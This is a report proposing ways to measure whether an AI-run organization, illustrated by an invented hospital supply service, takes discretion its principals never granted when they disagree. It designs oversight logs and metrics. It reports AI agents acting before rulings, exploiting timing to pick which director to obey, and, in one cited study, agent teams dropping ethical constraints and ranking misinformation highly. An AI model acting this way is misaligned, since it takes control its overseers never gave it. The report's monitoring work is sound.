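# Measuring Whether an AI-Run Organization Gains Discretion When Its Principals Disagree

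## What the measures are meant to detect

An AI organization is a firm, agency or unit in which AI agents make most of the operating decisions. A principal is a person or body with a recognized right to direct it. An AI organization often has several principals, much as a public hospital answers to its managers, its senior doctors and the state. When principals disagree and nobody with the authority to settle the matter does so, the organization may end up deciding for itself. One such case may be harmless, but a steady rise in them would mean that control is passing from the principals to the AI without anyone having agreed to it.

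The problem is hard to see case by case because people review so little of what agents do. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through software tools and revises its plan as results come in, while people check its work far less often than it acts. The paper lists several governance failures, including harm that nobody can trace to a responsible party in the chain of principals. If a person checks one decision in fifty, a slow change in who settles disputes will show up only by counting who settled them across many cases.

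### A hospital supply service

In an invented example, an AI-run supply service for a group of hospitals buys drugs and equipment, moves stock between sites and logs 1,000 decisions a month. It has three principals: a finance director, a medical director and a regional health authority. Its mandate, the document that set it up, gives the three equal standing on stock levels and sends their disputes to the hospital group's board, whose decisions on them are called rulings. The board otherwise leaves the service alone.

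Many people have a stake in the service without being its principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The model should also consider the interests of other people. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) adds that the agent is accountable to its principal. Patients depend on the supply service but do not direct it. A drug company that emails the service to urge an early order does not direct it either, and under Anthropic's rules the email is information even if it contains commands. A dispute between the medical director and a supplier therefore does not count as disagreement among principals.

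### Granted and taken discretion

Discretion is the room an agent has to choose among actions without anyone directing or reversing the choice. *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, an unfinished manuscript about government agencies by Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, treats discretion as leeway within a given sphere of decisions. It reserves the broader term "autonomy" for an agency that forms its own goals and has the capacity to achieve them. The measures here concern only discretion, because the supply service can end up settling its principals' disputes without any goals of its own if orders fall due while the directors are still arguing.

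Granted discretion is what the principals knowingly gave, in the mandate or in a later decision. Taken discretion is any discretion the organization exercises without such a grant, whatever its motive. Caughey and colleagues find a similar distinction in research on European agencies, between the formal autonomy set by law and the real autonomy an agency has in practice. Formal autonomy tends to stay the same until the law changes, while real autonomy varies with the agency's culture and the power of the people around it.

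A grant can be concrete. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, requires a model doing multi-step work to stay within an agreed "scope of autonomy" (OpenAI, 2025). The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable (such as spending money) and when the model must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording the scope with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time. It also wants every scope to include a timer, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. The model must ask before doing anything outside the scope, even if the action looks good for the user.

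Suppose the supply service's scope lets it reorder any listed item below a price limit until the end of March. An order for surgical gloves on March 30 exercises granted discretion. If the scope isn't renewed, the same order on April 1 exercises taken discretion, even if the purchase is sensible.

A count of how often the principals reverse the service, though simpler, would be nearly useless by itself. Caughey and colleagues, citing the political scientists Kiewiet and McCubbins, point out that a perfectly obedient agent whom nobody ever reverses looks identical to an agent whom nobody can control. If the principals overturn none of the 1,000 decisions in a month, the service may be faithful, or they may have stopped looking. Telling these apart requires a record of what the principals wanted at the time. It also helps to look at decisions on which the principals disagreed. Caughey and colleagues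 concede that autonomy may be observable in practice only when preferences conflict. The same difficulty applies here, because as long as everyone wants what the service is already doing, nobody learns whether it would have followed a different order.

### Four situations

The service can face four situations when it makes a choice. All four can arise when it decides whether to buy a six-month reserve of an expensive antifungal drug that has become hard to get.

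Even when all three principals want the reserve and the service orders it, the service may still have wide latitude over the supplier and the delivery date.

Principals may give conflicting instructions. For example, the medical director orders the reserve, the finance director forbids tying up the money, and the health authority has said nothing about this drug. This is an unresolved disagreement until the board rules, because the principals want incompatible things and no valid ruling has settled the matter.

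A gap occurs when no principal has given an instruction that covers a choice. For example, the manufacturer starts selling the drug in two vial sizes, and no instruction covers the choice between them. The health authority's silence in the dispute over the reserve does not create a gap, because the other two principals have given instructions.

A principal may also be out of reach. For example, the service's instructions may require the medical director's approval before it substitutes another drug, and stocks may run out overnight while the director is on a long flight. This differs from a gap because the instructions specify who decides, but the service cannot get an answer in time.

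These situations can overlap. If the directors disagree about the reserve and the board cannot meet before Thursday, the matter is still an unresolved disagreement, and the service should log the board's absence separately. If the service reported everything under one label, such as "acted without instruction", its principals would not know which remedy was needed. A gap in the instructions calls for fuller instructions, a dispute calls for a ruling, and an unreachable director mainly calls for a deputy.

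Developers expect their models to fill gaps. When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess, stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. In agentic work, the model should lean towards caution and limit irreversible harm. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to consider what the business deploying it would most plausibly want, and they count needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. Filling a gap is therefore not a warning sign in itself, since a supply service that asked about every vial size would be unusable.

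### What a ranking of instructions settles

Both companies publish an order of precedence for instructions. OpenAI's has five levels, each of which overrides those below it. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by system rules set by OpenAI, instructions from developers who build products on the model, instructions from users, and guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. Askell and colleagues name three types of principal and give them trust in roughly this order: Anthropic, operators (companies or individuals that build on the model), and users. They say this is "not a strict hierarchy", since users keep some protections that no operator can remove. In a genuine conflict between an operator and a user, Claude should lean towards the operator, unless that would mean, for example, actively harming the user.

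Such rankings work well for disputes between levels. If a ward pharmacist asks the supply service to break a price limit set by the hospital group, the limit holds under either scheme. A dispute between the two directors is harder to settle because both speak for the hospital group. Under Anthropic's rules, a party's rank depends on its role in the conversation, whatever kind of entity it is. If both directors write the service's standing instructions, both are operators and have the same rank, so the ranking doesn't determine which of them the service should follow.

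Under OpenAI's rule for instructions at the same level, the later one supersedes the earlier. Askell and colleagues say much the same about changes within a conversation, though "not always". This makes sense when one person changes their mind, but when two directors disagree, it favors whoever wrote last. Say the finance director forbids the purchase on Monday, the medical director orders it on Tuesday, and the finance director repeats the ban on Wednesday. A service that acts on Tuesday evening buys the drug, and one that acts on Thursday does not. Since the service controls when it acts, it can choose which director to obey, which a tie-break rule ought to prevent.

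Inaction is no better as a tie-break. OpenAI prescribes it when two root-level principles conflict, which is reasonable for rules that are mostly prohibitions. In the drug reserve case, inaction would mean no purchase, so the finance director would win every time.

Qian and colleagues note that when there is only one principal, that principal can settle any conflict by fiat. Independent principals have to agree among themselves, follow a policy they adopted beforehand, or turn to an arbiter they have accepted. The paper deals with separate agents that each serve a different principal, such as two engineers' coding agents editing the same files. The supply service is instead one service with three principals, but it also lacks a natural decider. It is better off than the engineers because its mandate names the board as arbiter, though this helps only if the board rules. OpenAI's *Inside our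 approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in written rules generally, comparing them to a constitution that cannot anticipate every case and needs "explicit rulings" to supplement it.

### Ways to respond to the dispute

Until the board rules, the service could hold the order and ask the board to decide, sending it both directors' instructions and the date by which the supplier needs an answer. This leaves the decision with the board, as the mandate requires. But it delays the order and takes up the board's attention. The demand on attention is easy to underestimate. OpenAI warns that a user who faces too many requests for confirmation may get into the habit of approving all of them.

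The organization could wait without telling anyone. If the supplier's offer lapses on Friday, waiting will have settled the disagreement in the finance director's favor, even though it looks modest. A log that covers only purchases will have no record of this.

The organization could place the medical director's order or formally decline it, but either action would side with one principal before anyone has ruled on the dispute.

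As a third option, the service could buy two months' supply. A human manager might be praised for this, but no principal asked for a two-month reserve, and this response relies more on the service's own judgment than any of the others.

Whether the two-month purchase counts as taken discretion depends on the mandate. If the three principals had agreed in advance that the service should hold two months' stock of any disputed drug until the board rules, the same purchase would be granted discretion. The board might also approve the purchase afterwards. Later approval by principals with the authority to give it is ratification, which applies only to that order and does not authorize later ones.

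### Growth that accompanies conflict

The measures are meant to detect whether taken discretion grows as conflict among the principals grows. This is separate from how autonomous a service is. Suppose the supply service handles 980 of its 1,000 monthly decisions with no person involved, all within written limits, and sends every dispute to the board. It is highly autonomous but takes no discretion. A second hospital group runs a less autonomous service that refers 300 decisions a month to people. In January its principals disagreed over 20 decisions, and the service made 5 of them before any ruling. In June they disagreed over 60, and it made 40. The second service is the one to worry about. More disagreement explains part of the rise, but at January's rate the service would have made only 15 of June's 60 disputed decisions, and the other 25 reflect a greater readiness to act alone.

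The measures are meant to detect cases where a split between the principals gives the service more discretion, for instance because neither director can reverse its decisions alone, and the service uses that discretion. An increase in discretion that the principals grant, such as a higher spending limit, does not count. Nor does a rise in disputes if the service refers every one to the board, because the problem is then between the principals and not with the service.

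Three measures could show whether an AI-run organization gains discretion when its principals disagree. The unresolved-conflict share is the fraction of all its decisions that the organization makes while its principals still disagree about them. The default-fill rate is the fraction of gaps that the AI fills with its own choice without asking. The third measure, the link between conflict and autonomous action, is how much more often the organization acts alone in periods, or on subjects, where its principals disagree more.

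All three measures are proposals. No working AI organization seems to report them, so the case for each rests on indirect evidence from tests of AI agents, studies of human institutions, statistical monitoring in other fields, and hospitals' experience with emergency access to patient records.

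## How disagreement among principals widens or narrows discretion

An agent may not gain discretion when its principals disagree. Political scientists have long debated this question for American government agencies, which answer to both the president and Congress. Some of their models predict that conflict widens an agency's discretion and others that it narrows it, depending largely on who has the power to undo the agency's actions.

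### When reversal takes both principals

Suppose the supply service has to decide how many days' stock of a drug to hold, from 0 to 100. The finance director's ideal point is 30 days and the medical director's is 70, and each likes a level less the further it is from their ideal point. The health authority has no view, and the board is not ruling on it. The level the service chooses stays in place unless both directors agree on another.

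If the service holds 50 days of stock, the medical director would like to raise it to 60, but the finance director would refuse. The medical director would refuse a cut to 40. Every level from 30 to 70 is protected in the same way, because any move takes the stock further from what one of them wants. Levels outside that range are not protected. At 80 days, both directors would prefer anything between 60 and 80, so they can agree to reduce the stock.

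If the directors move further apart, to 20 and 80 days, the protected range widens from 40 days to 60, even though nobody has amended the mandate.

The idea goes back to Hammond and Knott (1996), in *Who Controls the Bureaucracy?*, and to related work on institutions that can veto each other's proposals. Kim (2005), in *Political Institutions and Bureaucratic Autonomy in the U.S. Regulatory Policy Process*, explains that Hammond and Knott measure an agency's autonomy by the size of the set of policies that the president and Congress cannot overturn. Caughey and colleagues object that such models measure discretion rather than autonomy, and discretion is what we want to measure here.

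Kim also works out how a strategic agency uses its discretion. It adopts the policy it likes best if that lies inside the range, and otherwise adopts the nearest end of the range. So a service that would hold 90 days if nobody could object holds 70 when the directors prefer 30 and 70, and 80 when they prefer 20 and 80. A service that would hold 55 does so in both cases.

Adding a principal whose consent is also needed widens the range of discretion only if that principal's preference lies outside it. For example, adding a health authority that wants 50 days leaves the range unchanged, while adding one that wants 85 days extends it to 85.

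The range can also move without growing. If the directors shift from 30 and 70 days to 50 and 90, the range is still 40 days wide, but a service holding 40 days now has to increase to 50, which is obedience rather than a sign of more discretion. Kim therefore expects the position of the range to shift the average of an agency's choices, and its width to affect how much they vary. In Kim's simulations, the width mattered most when officials' own preferences were spread evenly, and least when they were bunched towards one end.

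### When one principal is enough

Greater disagreement can instead narrow the service's discretion if either director alone can cancel its decision and restore the old stock level. A new level then stands only if both directors like it at least as much as the old one. If the old level was 10 days, a finance director with an ideal point of 30 accepts anything from 10 to 50, since 50 is as far from 30 as 10 is. The medical director would accept levels well above 50, so the service can choose anything between 10 and 50. If the directors' ideal points move apart to 20 and 80, the finance director accepts nothing above 30, and the service's range shrinks from 40 days to 20.

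If the old level was already between the two ideal points, say at 50, the service can't change it, because any move would displease one of the directors, who would cancel it.

The service's mandate also lets the board rule alone. Suppose the board favors 50 days of stock and steps in only when the level is more than 10 days above or below that. The service can then hold anything from 40 to 60 days, however far apart the directors are.

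| Who can change the level | Directors at 30 and 70 | Directors at 20 and 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both directors together | 30 to 70 | 20 to 80 |
| Either director, by restoring an old level of 10 | 10 to 50 | 10 to 30 |
| Either director, by restoring an old level of 50 | 50 only | 50 only |
| The board alone, if the stock is more than 10 days from 50 | 40 to 60 | 40 to 60 |

If either director could also impose a new figure, each new instruction would replace the last. The service would then regain influence by choosing when to act, as it did in the dispute over the antifungal drug.

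The mandate does not always show which row applies. Caughey and colleagues complain that most spatial models let principals only accept or veto a policy, leaving out delay, amendment and punishment. A finance director who can freeze the service's purchasing account has a veto in practice, even if the mandate requires both directors to agree. A formal right to cancel gives little control once the supplier has shipped the drug and won't take it back.

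### More overseers without more conflict

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative committees that agree on the project they want from an agency. The project costs D = θ − ξ, where θ is what it would cost if the agency made no effort to save, and ξ is the saving from its effort. The committees see only D, so they can't tell an expensive project from a lack of effort. Either can pay for an audit, which reveals θ with some probability, and both see the result.

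Because the directors share the benefit of checking, they may check too little. Suppose a thorough check of the supply service takes 15 hours of one director's time and saves each of the two directors 10 hours of later work. The check would save them 20 hours in total, but neither director would gain by doing it alone. If it took 8 hours, either director would gain by doing it alone, and if it took 25, it wouldn't be worth doing. The directors therefore check too little only when the check takes between 10 and 20 hours. Gailmard writes that under-auditing is "by no means guaranteed".

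More reliable audits can make under-auditing worse. They raise the benefit both to the overseer who audits and to the one who doesn't, which widens the range of audit costs at which too little auditing happens. In some cases a better audit leaves the principals worse off overall, because one of them stops checking.

The committees also lose when no audit succeeds. An agency with easy work gains by pretending that it is hard, so principals have to leave it some reward for honesty, and they settle for less effort to keep that reward small. Under a single principal, the marginal cost of effort, e′(ξ), equals s₁ + s₂ − [F(θ)/f(θ)]e″(ξ). Here s₁ and s₂ are the two committees' shares of the project's cost, F(θ) is the probability that the underlying cost is θ or lower, f(θ) is its density, and e″(ξ) is how fast the marginal cost rises with effort. Two principals who set their rewards separately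 subtract the last term twice, because neither counts the harm to the other. When both know θ, they subtract nothing.

The number of principals and their disagreement are therefore separate causes of lost control. If two directors both want 50 days, the service has no protected range, but each director may still skip the purchase log because they expect the other to read it. A hospital group's service may act alone more often after the group adds a fourth principal, even if no new dispute arises.

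In a model by Madsen and Prat (2026), principals extract larger concessions from an agent when they are better aligned with each other. This is consistent with the spatial result for joint reversal, though the model concerns what principals can obtain from an agent, not which of its actions they can undo.

### Why a quarrel can tighten control

Langbein (2008), in *Controlling Federal Agencies*, presents the rival predictions. Politicians who cannot agree may save themselves trouble by passing a vague law and leaving the details to the agency, which gives its staff more discretion. But conflict also produces rules, which the political scientist Terry Moe, quoted by Kim, attributes to politicians constraining one another to protect their interests from opponents. A president at odds with Congress also has more reason to place political appointees over career staff and have them supervise the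 work closely.

Staff can become timid when it is unclear what their principals want. Langbein expects a cautious employee in this position to repeat yesterday's action, as long as it annoyed nobody. Such an employee may have a lot of formal discretion and use none of it.

Theories of how legislatures write laws also make opposite predictions. As Kim reports, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) expect conflict between the president and Congress to produce more detailed laws and less discretion, and conflict within Congress, between a committee and the full chamber, to produce less detailed laws and more discretion. Huber and Shipan (2002) expect conflict to widen discretion overall, because a president with a veto will sign only a bill that lets the agency do something the president prefers to the existing policy, and because two chambers that disagree find it hard to negotiate details.

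These theories are about granted discretion. Hammond and Knott's model assumes an agency that already has broad legal powers and predicts which of its choices will stand. Both kinds of theory can hold at once, which complicates measurement. Suppose the two directors stop trusting each other and cut the service's price limit from $5,000 to $1,000, because each fears the service will favor the other. They still have to act together to reverse a purchase. A $3,000 order that fell within the grant last month now counts as taken discretion and is also likely to stand, even though the service has behaved exactly as before.

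### An agent without a budget or a career

Human officials may want bigger budgets, promotion or a quiet life. The supply service spends money but keeps none for itself, and it has no career to protect. Because of this difference, some parts of the theory apply to it better than others.

The protected range is unchanged, because it depends only on what the directors want and what they can reverse. Free-riding on audits also still occurs, since the overseers are the ones who free-ride. Speed may make the range wider than in the model. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act too fast and irrevocably for people to step in before the action is complete. If the service can place an order and take delivery before the directors intervene, even a level that both of them dislike will stand for a while.

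An AI service could lean to one side within the range without any self-interest, though whether it would is harder to say. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the divergence between agent and principal partly to objectives that nobody can write out completely and to information that the principal never sees, such as a vendor's web page. *Governing AI Agents* adds that capable agents tend to achieve what is easy to measure at the expense of what is not. If the hospital group scores the service on shortages and nobody counts expired drugs, the service will probably lean towards large stocks, much like an official who wants a bigger department. Rauba and Cepenas (2026) argue more broadly that economists' principal-agent models suit systems of AI agents because these systems have the two features the models require, private information that is hard to observe and goals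 that diverge. Theirs is a position paper, and the argument needs testing in working organizations.

Rewards and threats carry over poorly from human agents to AI. Incentive pay, the usual remedy for wayward managers, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) tested two models on 60 tasks, with 240 runs in total, and found that incentive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the agent's computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. That looks more like the effect of better equipment than of stronger motivation. The experiment was small and did not involve quarrelling principals, but it gives no reason to think that a director could influence the service with promises. The part of Gailmard's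 model that depends on rewarding effort is therefore weakly supported for AI, and so is the idea that an agent plays safe for fear of blame, as an employee might. An AI service might still repeat yesterday's order because its training or instructions favor the familiar, but that would need separate evidence.

It is also doubtful that the agency knows where its principals stand and picks its best point accordingly, as Kim assumes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks that included conflicting instructions from several users, such as a chief executive who halts a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. Leading models often failed to keep a stable order of priority, even though they could see each user's level of authority. Newer models may do better, but a model has even less basis for setting priorities when two directors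 hold equal rank.

A service with this weakness might hold 35 days of stock one month and 65 the next, and neither level would be overturned. Its choices would vary more as the directors moved apart, as Kim predicts for a strategic agency, even though the service had no strategy. It would still be exercising taken discretion, but the remedy would be a clearer rule for handling disputes, and searching for hidden aims would probably be wasted effort.

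### What to predict before counting

Anyone who measures how conflict relates to autonomous action should record, for each type of decision, who can reverse it and how quickly. Pooling the types can hide opposite changes. Suppose the directors have 50 disputes in January over stock levels, which they can change only together, and 50 over new suppliers, which either director can cancel. The service acts before a ruling in 10 of the stock disputes and 20 of the supplier disputes. By June the directors are further apart, and for the same number of disputes the figures are 20 and 10. A combined measure shows no change, because the total is 30 out of 100 in both months, even though the service acted on its own more often on stock and less often on suppliers as the conflict grew.

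A count of disputes also doesn't show how far apart the principals are, which sets the width of the protected range. If one principal wants 48 days and another wants 52, the service has almost nothing to decide, but if they want 20 and 80, it has a great deal to decide. Where a decision has a natural scale, the service should record the figure each principal wanted.

A service may not use the extra room that a wider disagreement gives it. One that would hold 55 days of stock anyway will do so whether the directors want 30 and 70 days or 20 and 80, so its conduct doesn't show that it gained 20 days of room. A change in conduct can also mislead. If the stock rises from 70 to 80 days when the medical director's preferred level does, the service may prefer large stocks or simply be siding with the medical director. An evaluator can tell which by looking at a drug with a short shelf life and a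 bulk discount, for which the finance director wants 70 days and the medical director 30. A service that prefers large stocks will hold 70 days, while one that sides with the medical director will hold 30.

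## Recording decisions, instructions and disagreements

All three measures depend on counts of decisions, so their accuracy depends on the decision log. If the supply service logs only what it bought and when, nobody can work out in June which of January's purchases the directors were arguing about. The log also needs to show what each principal wanted at the time, which instructions applied, and whether anyone with authority had ruled on the disagreement.

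### What counts as one decision

Software for AI agents typically logs tool calls, which are single actions such as opening a web page or sending an order, but these are a poor unit for counting decisions. The service might make 40 tool calls to buy one drug, most of them to check stock and compare prices, and only the last commits the hospitals to anything. Counting all 40 as decisions would make disputed decisions look rare.

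A better unit is a choice that takes effect outside the service, such as placing an order, cancelling one or moving stock. Letting a deadline pass should also count if doing so rules out something a principal had asked for.

Everything the service does to answer one question counts as one decision. If it meets a request for a six-month reserve with six monthly orders, those orders are one decision. A new decision starts only when a principal changes position, a ruling arrives or the service changes course. Without this rule, the figures can change even when the service treats disputes exactly as before. For example, a service that makes 50 of its 1,000 monthly decisions under unresolved disagreement has a share of 5%. If a software update splits its weekly glove orders into daily ones and adds 500 entries, the share falls to 3.3%.

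The service should open the record when the question arises, because if it waits until after the purchase, it could write the record to fit what it did. In the stricter sessions of Qian and colleagues' protocol for agents that serve different principals, an agent must likewise announce its objective and the resources it will touch before it proposes or commits a change.

### A completed record

In this example, the service buys two months' supply of the antifungal drug while the directors are still arguing over the six-month reserve.

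| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether to buy a six-month reserve of the antifungal drug |
| Opened | Monday, March 2, 9:15 |
| Decision | Ordered two months' supply on Wednesday, March 4, 16:40 |
| Latest time to decide | Friday, March 6, 17:00, when the supplier's offer lapses |
| Stakes | $60,000; 11 patients on the drug; three weeks of stock left |
| Reversibility | Free cancellation until dispatch on Thursday at 8:00; no returns after that |
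| Instructions in force | Mandate (equal standing, disputes go to the board); finance director's ban; medical director's order; no rule on interim stock |
| Finance director's position | No reserve (Monday, 14:20) |
| Medical director's position | Six months (Tuesday, 10:05) |
| Health authority's position | Unknown; asked on Tuesday at 11:30, no reply |
| Ruling sought | Yes, from the board, Tuesday, 11:30 |
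| Ruling before the decision | None |
| Ratification | Board approved the order on Thursday, 15:00 |

The times are the most important part of this record. The service acted before any ruling, so the decision falls under unresolved disagreement, and the board's approval on Thursday does not change that. Ratification needs its own field so that it never overwrites the original entry. The times also show that the board met a full day before the offer lapsed, so the service did not need to act on Wednesday. The supplier dispatched the drug seven hours before the board met, and by the time it met, nobody could cancel the order for free. An entry with only "approved by the board" would omit all of these facts.

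Instructions change, so the record should include the version that applied at the time and when each version arrived. If the finance director had sent the ban at 16:39 on Wednesday and the service had not read it until 16:41, the service would not have been ignoring anyone. Qian and colleagues attach a logical clock value to every important message so that an auditor can reconstruct what each participant knew at each step.

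The ruling field must name who ruled. In Qian and colleagues' software, the coordinator rejects a ruling from anyone who lacks the authority to make it at that stage of the dispute. An email from the finance director's deputy saying the matter is closed would therefore not count as a ruling here.

It also helps to keep separate records of whose instruction the service followed and how well it carried the instruction out. Yang and colleagues test the two separately, with 304 scenarios about which requests to accept and 1,298 other scenarios about producing the work. If the service sides with the medical director and then orders the wrong strength of the drug, that error is not evidence about its discretion.

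### Detecting and grading a dispute

The clearest sign of a dispute is a pair of instructions that can't both be followed. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions to AI agents, uses a strict version of this test. Most of its scenarios contain five instructions, of which the agent can follow only one, and a simple program, never an AI judge, checks which one it followed. In one scenario, each instruction requires a different capitalization pattern for field names, and a name can match at most one. The scenarios don't specify who gave each instruction, because the experimenters assign that later.

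Whoever labels the supply service's decisions should follow the same sequence, first asking whether a single course of action could satisfy both orders and only then looking at who gave them. A ban on the antifungal reserve contradicts an order for it, but an order to cut drug spending by 5% does not, because the service could save the money elsewhere.

Sometimes both orders come from the same person. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes six agents that ran daily operations at a university lab. The main agent was told to ask first about anything uncertain and also to be resourceful before asking, and no software enforced a ranking between the two instructions. If the finance director alone gave the supply service such a pair, the director would need to clarify them. The service should log the contradiction, but the conflict rate should exclude it because it isn't a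 disagreement among principals.

When the stated positions have a natural scale, the distance between them measures the size of the disagreement. If the finance director wants no reserve and the medical director wants six months' reserve at $30,000 a month, they are $180,000 apart. Two directors who want 30 and 50 days' stock of gloves, at $100 a day, are $2,000 apart. Converting both disagreements to dollars makes them comparable but leaves out the risk to patients, which belongs under stakes.

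Some choices, such as which supplier to use, have no natural scale. For these, the service can ask each principal which options they could accept. The disagreement could be graded 0 if the principals want the same thing, 1 if they want different things but have all said they could accept the same option, and 2 if there is no such option. Grades 1 and 2 both count towards the conflict rate, and the grades show whether a rise in that rate comes from minor disagreements or serious ones.

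A field for the reason behind each dispute would also be useful. The categories in Qian and colleagues' protocol include contradictory goals, contradictory assumptions and disputes over authority. If the medical director expects the shortage to last until autumn and the finance director expects it to end in April, a call to the manufacturer might settle the matter without a ruling.

Silence is harder to grade. Qian and colleagues let a participant mark a conflict as "seen", "accepted" or "disputed", so that nobody can treat a read receipt as consent. If nobody rules on the conflict before a time limit, their protocol freezes the affected resources but leaves the conflict open. The supply service's record should likewise keep the dispute open while the board is silent, and show how long the board has had the request. If a principal has not answered a request for a position, the record should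 list that position as unknown.

### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give a formal classification that can be adapted to principals. They studied how people and AI models apply written principles, such as "be helpful" and "avoid harm", when choosing the better of two chatbot responses. For a principle c in the set C and two responses, y₀ and y₁, Pref(c) is 1 if c favors y₁, −1 if it favors y₀, and 0 if it favors neither. Each pair of responses falls into exactly one of three classes.

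| Class | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Pref(c₁) × Pref(c₂) ≠ −1 for all c₁, c₂ in C, and Pref(c) ≠ 0 for some c in C | At least one principle favors a response and none favors the other |
| Conflict | Pref(c₁) × Pref(c₂) = −1 for some c₁, c₂ in C | At least two principles favor different responses |
| Indifference | Pref(c) = 0 for all c in C | No principle favors either response |

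With 21 principles and two widely used datasets of human preferences, they found conflict in 15–20% of pairs.

When the formulas are applied to the supply service, y₁ is buying the reserve, y₀ is not buying it, and the three principals replace the principles. The medical director scores 1, the finance director −1 and the health authority, provisionally, 0. The product of the two directors' scores is 1 × −1 = −1, so this is a conflict whatever the health authority thinks.

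A score of 0 is ambiguous for principals, however. A principle scores 0 when it has no bearing on the choice, but a principal may score 0 because they don't mind or because they haven't answered. If the finance director were on leave and had said nothing, the formula would show a consensus for a $180,000 purchase that the director would have forbidden. Principals therefore need a fourth value, "unknown", and no decision with an unknown in it should count as a consensus. The distinction also matters when nobody favors either option, because principals who have all said they don't mind have granted the service the choice, while principals who have given no instruction have left a gap in their instructions.

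Unlike a conflict between principles, a disagreement between principals can change when they change their minds or accept a ruling. The record therefore needs to classify the disagreement as it stood when the service acted. A valid ruling resolves it even if both directors still think they were right.

The annotators and the supply service also differ in their right to choose. Buyl and colleagues ask annotators to choose between conflicting principles, so they treat such conflict as a place where someone has to use judgment. The supply service doesn't have that job unless its principals gave it one. If all the principals want the same thing and the service does the opposite, it has disobeyed them. That is serious, but it needs a separate count because the principals didn't disagree.

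Buyl and colleagues also warn that making principles more specific can reduce conflict but increase indifference. Rewriting instructions could have a similar effect. If the directors replace "keep plenty in stock" and "keep costs down" with detailed rules for 200 named drugs, they will argue less about those drugs, but the rules may not cover a newly licensed drug. When the conflict rate falls and the number of such gaps rises in the same month, an evaluator should check whether somebody has rewritten the instructions.

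### Whether two labellers agree

People can disagree about whether a decision was in dispute, so at least two labellers should classify a sample independently. Suppose two labellers read the same 200 records. They agree that 8 decisions were disputed and 180 were not, and each marks 6 others as disputed that the other labeller does not. Their agreement rate is 188 out of 200, or 94%.

The 94% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because most decisions are plainly undisputed and the labellers would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each labeller marks 14 of 200 decisions, or 7%, as disputed, so pₑ = 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.87)/(1 − 0.87), or about 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Krippendorff's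 alpha has a similar scale and, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, can also handle missing labels and more than two labellers.

In the example, the two labellers agreed on only 8 of the 20 decisions that at least one of them called disputed. A manager who compared only the totals would miss this disagreement, because both labellers would report 14 disputes.

Kappa and alpha can also be very low when one label is rare, even if the labellers usually agree. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of labels, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". Because of this problem, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside both coefficients, and the supply service's evaluators should do the same. Small samples make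 the problem worse. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) notes that with 100 texts and a rare label, changing one label can shift alpha sharply. One remedy is to test the labellers on extra records from likely disputes, and to correct for this oversampling when estimating the monthly rate.

Asking labellers clear questions probably helps more than any choice of agreement coefficient. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three AI judges rated 200 records of agents moving through a simulated city. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.65 on whether an agent headed coherently for its destination, but only 0.20 on how susceptible it was to manipulation. "Did the finance director's message of March 2 forbid this purchase?" is therefore a better question for labellers than "Were the directors in conflict?"

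### One record for the whole organization

Instructions can get lost between agents inside the service, so keeping a separate record for each agent may not be enough. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, whose agents had different roles and a common goal. Ten of the 12 tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on conduct that US federal agencies had penalized, such as a bank's push for higher loan profits. The other two went to a software team, which had to build a news recommender and a policy for treating patients who might have sepsis.

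With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams met business goals better than single agents but did worse on ethics, which for the consultancy meant adherence to Anthropic's published constitution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more requests, and refusals received the top ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one, and gave the teams an average of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

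The transcripts suggest why. Manager agents split the work into subtasks, and constraints that nobody wrote into a subtask tended to disappear. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. When some agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation while another wrote code that ranked misinformation higher. Misinformation made up 88% of that team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

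Shen and colleagues did not study disputes among principals, but a director's ban could disappear in the same way. One of the supply service's agents might read the directors' emails, including the ban, and send a purchasing agent only the ticket "secure two months of antifungal by Friday". The purchasing agent's record would show a clear order and no dispute, even though the service as a whole acted while its principals disagreed. The instructions in force must therefore include every instruction that any part of the service received. A purchase that passes through five agents counts once, and one agent's approval of another's work never counts as a ruling.

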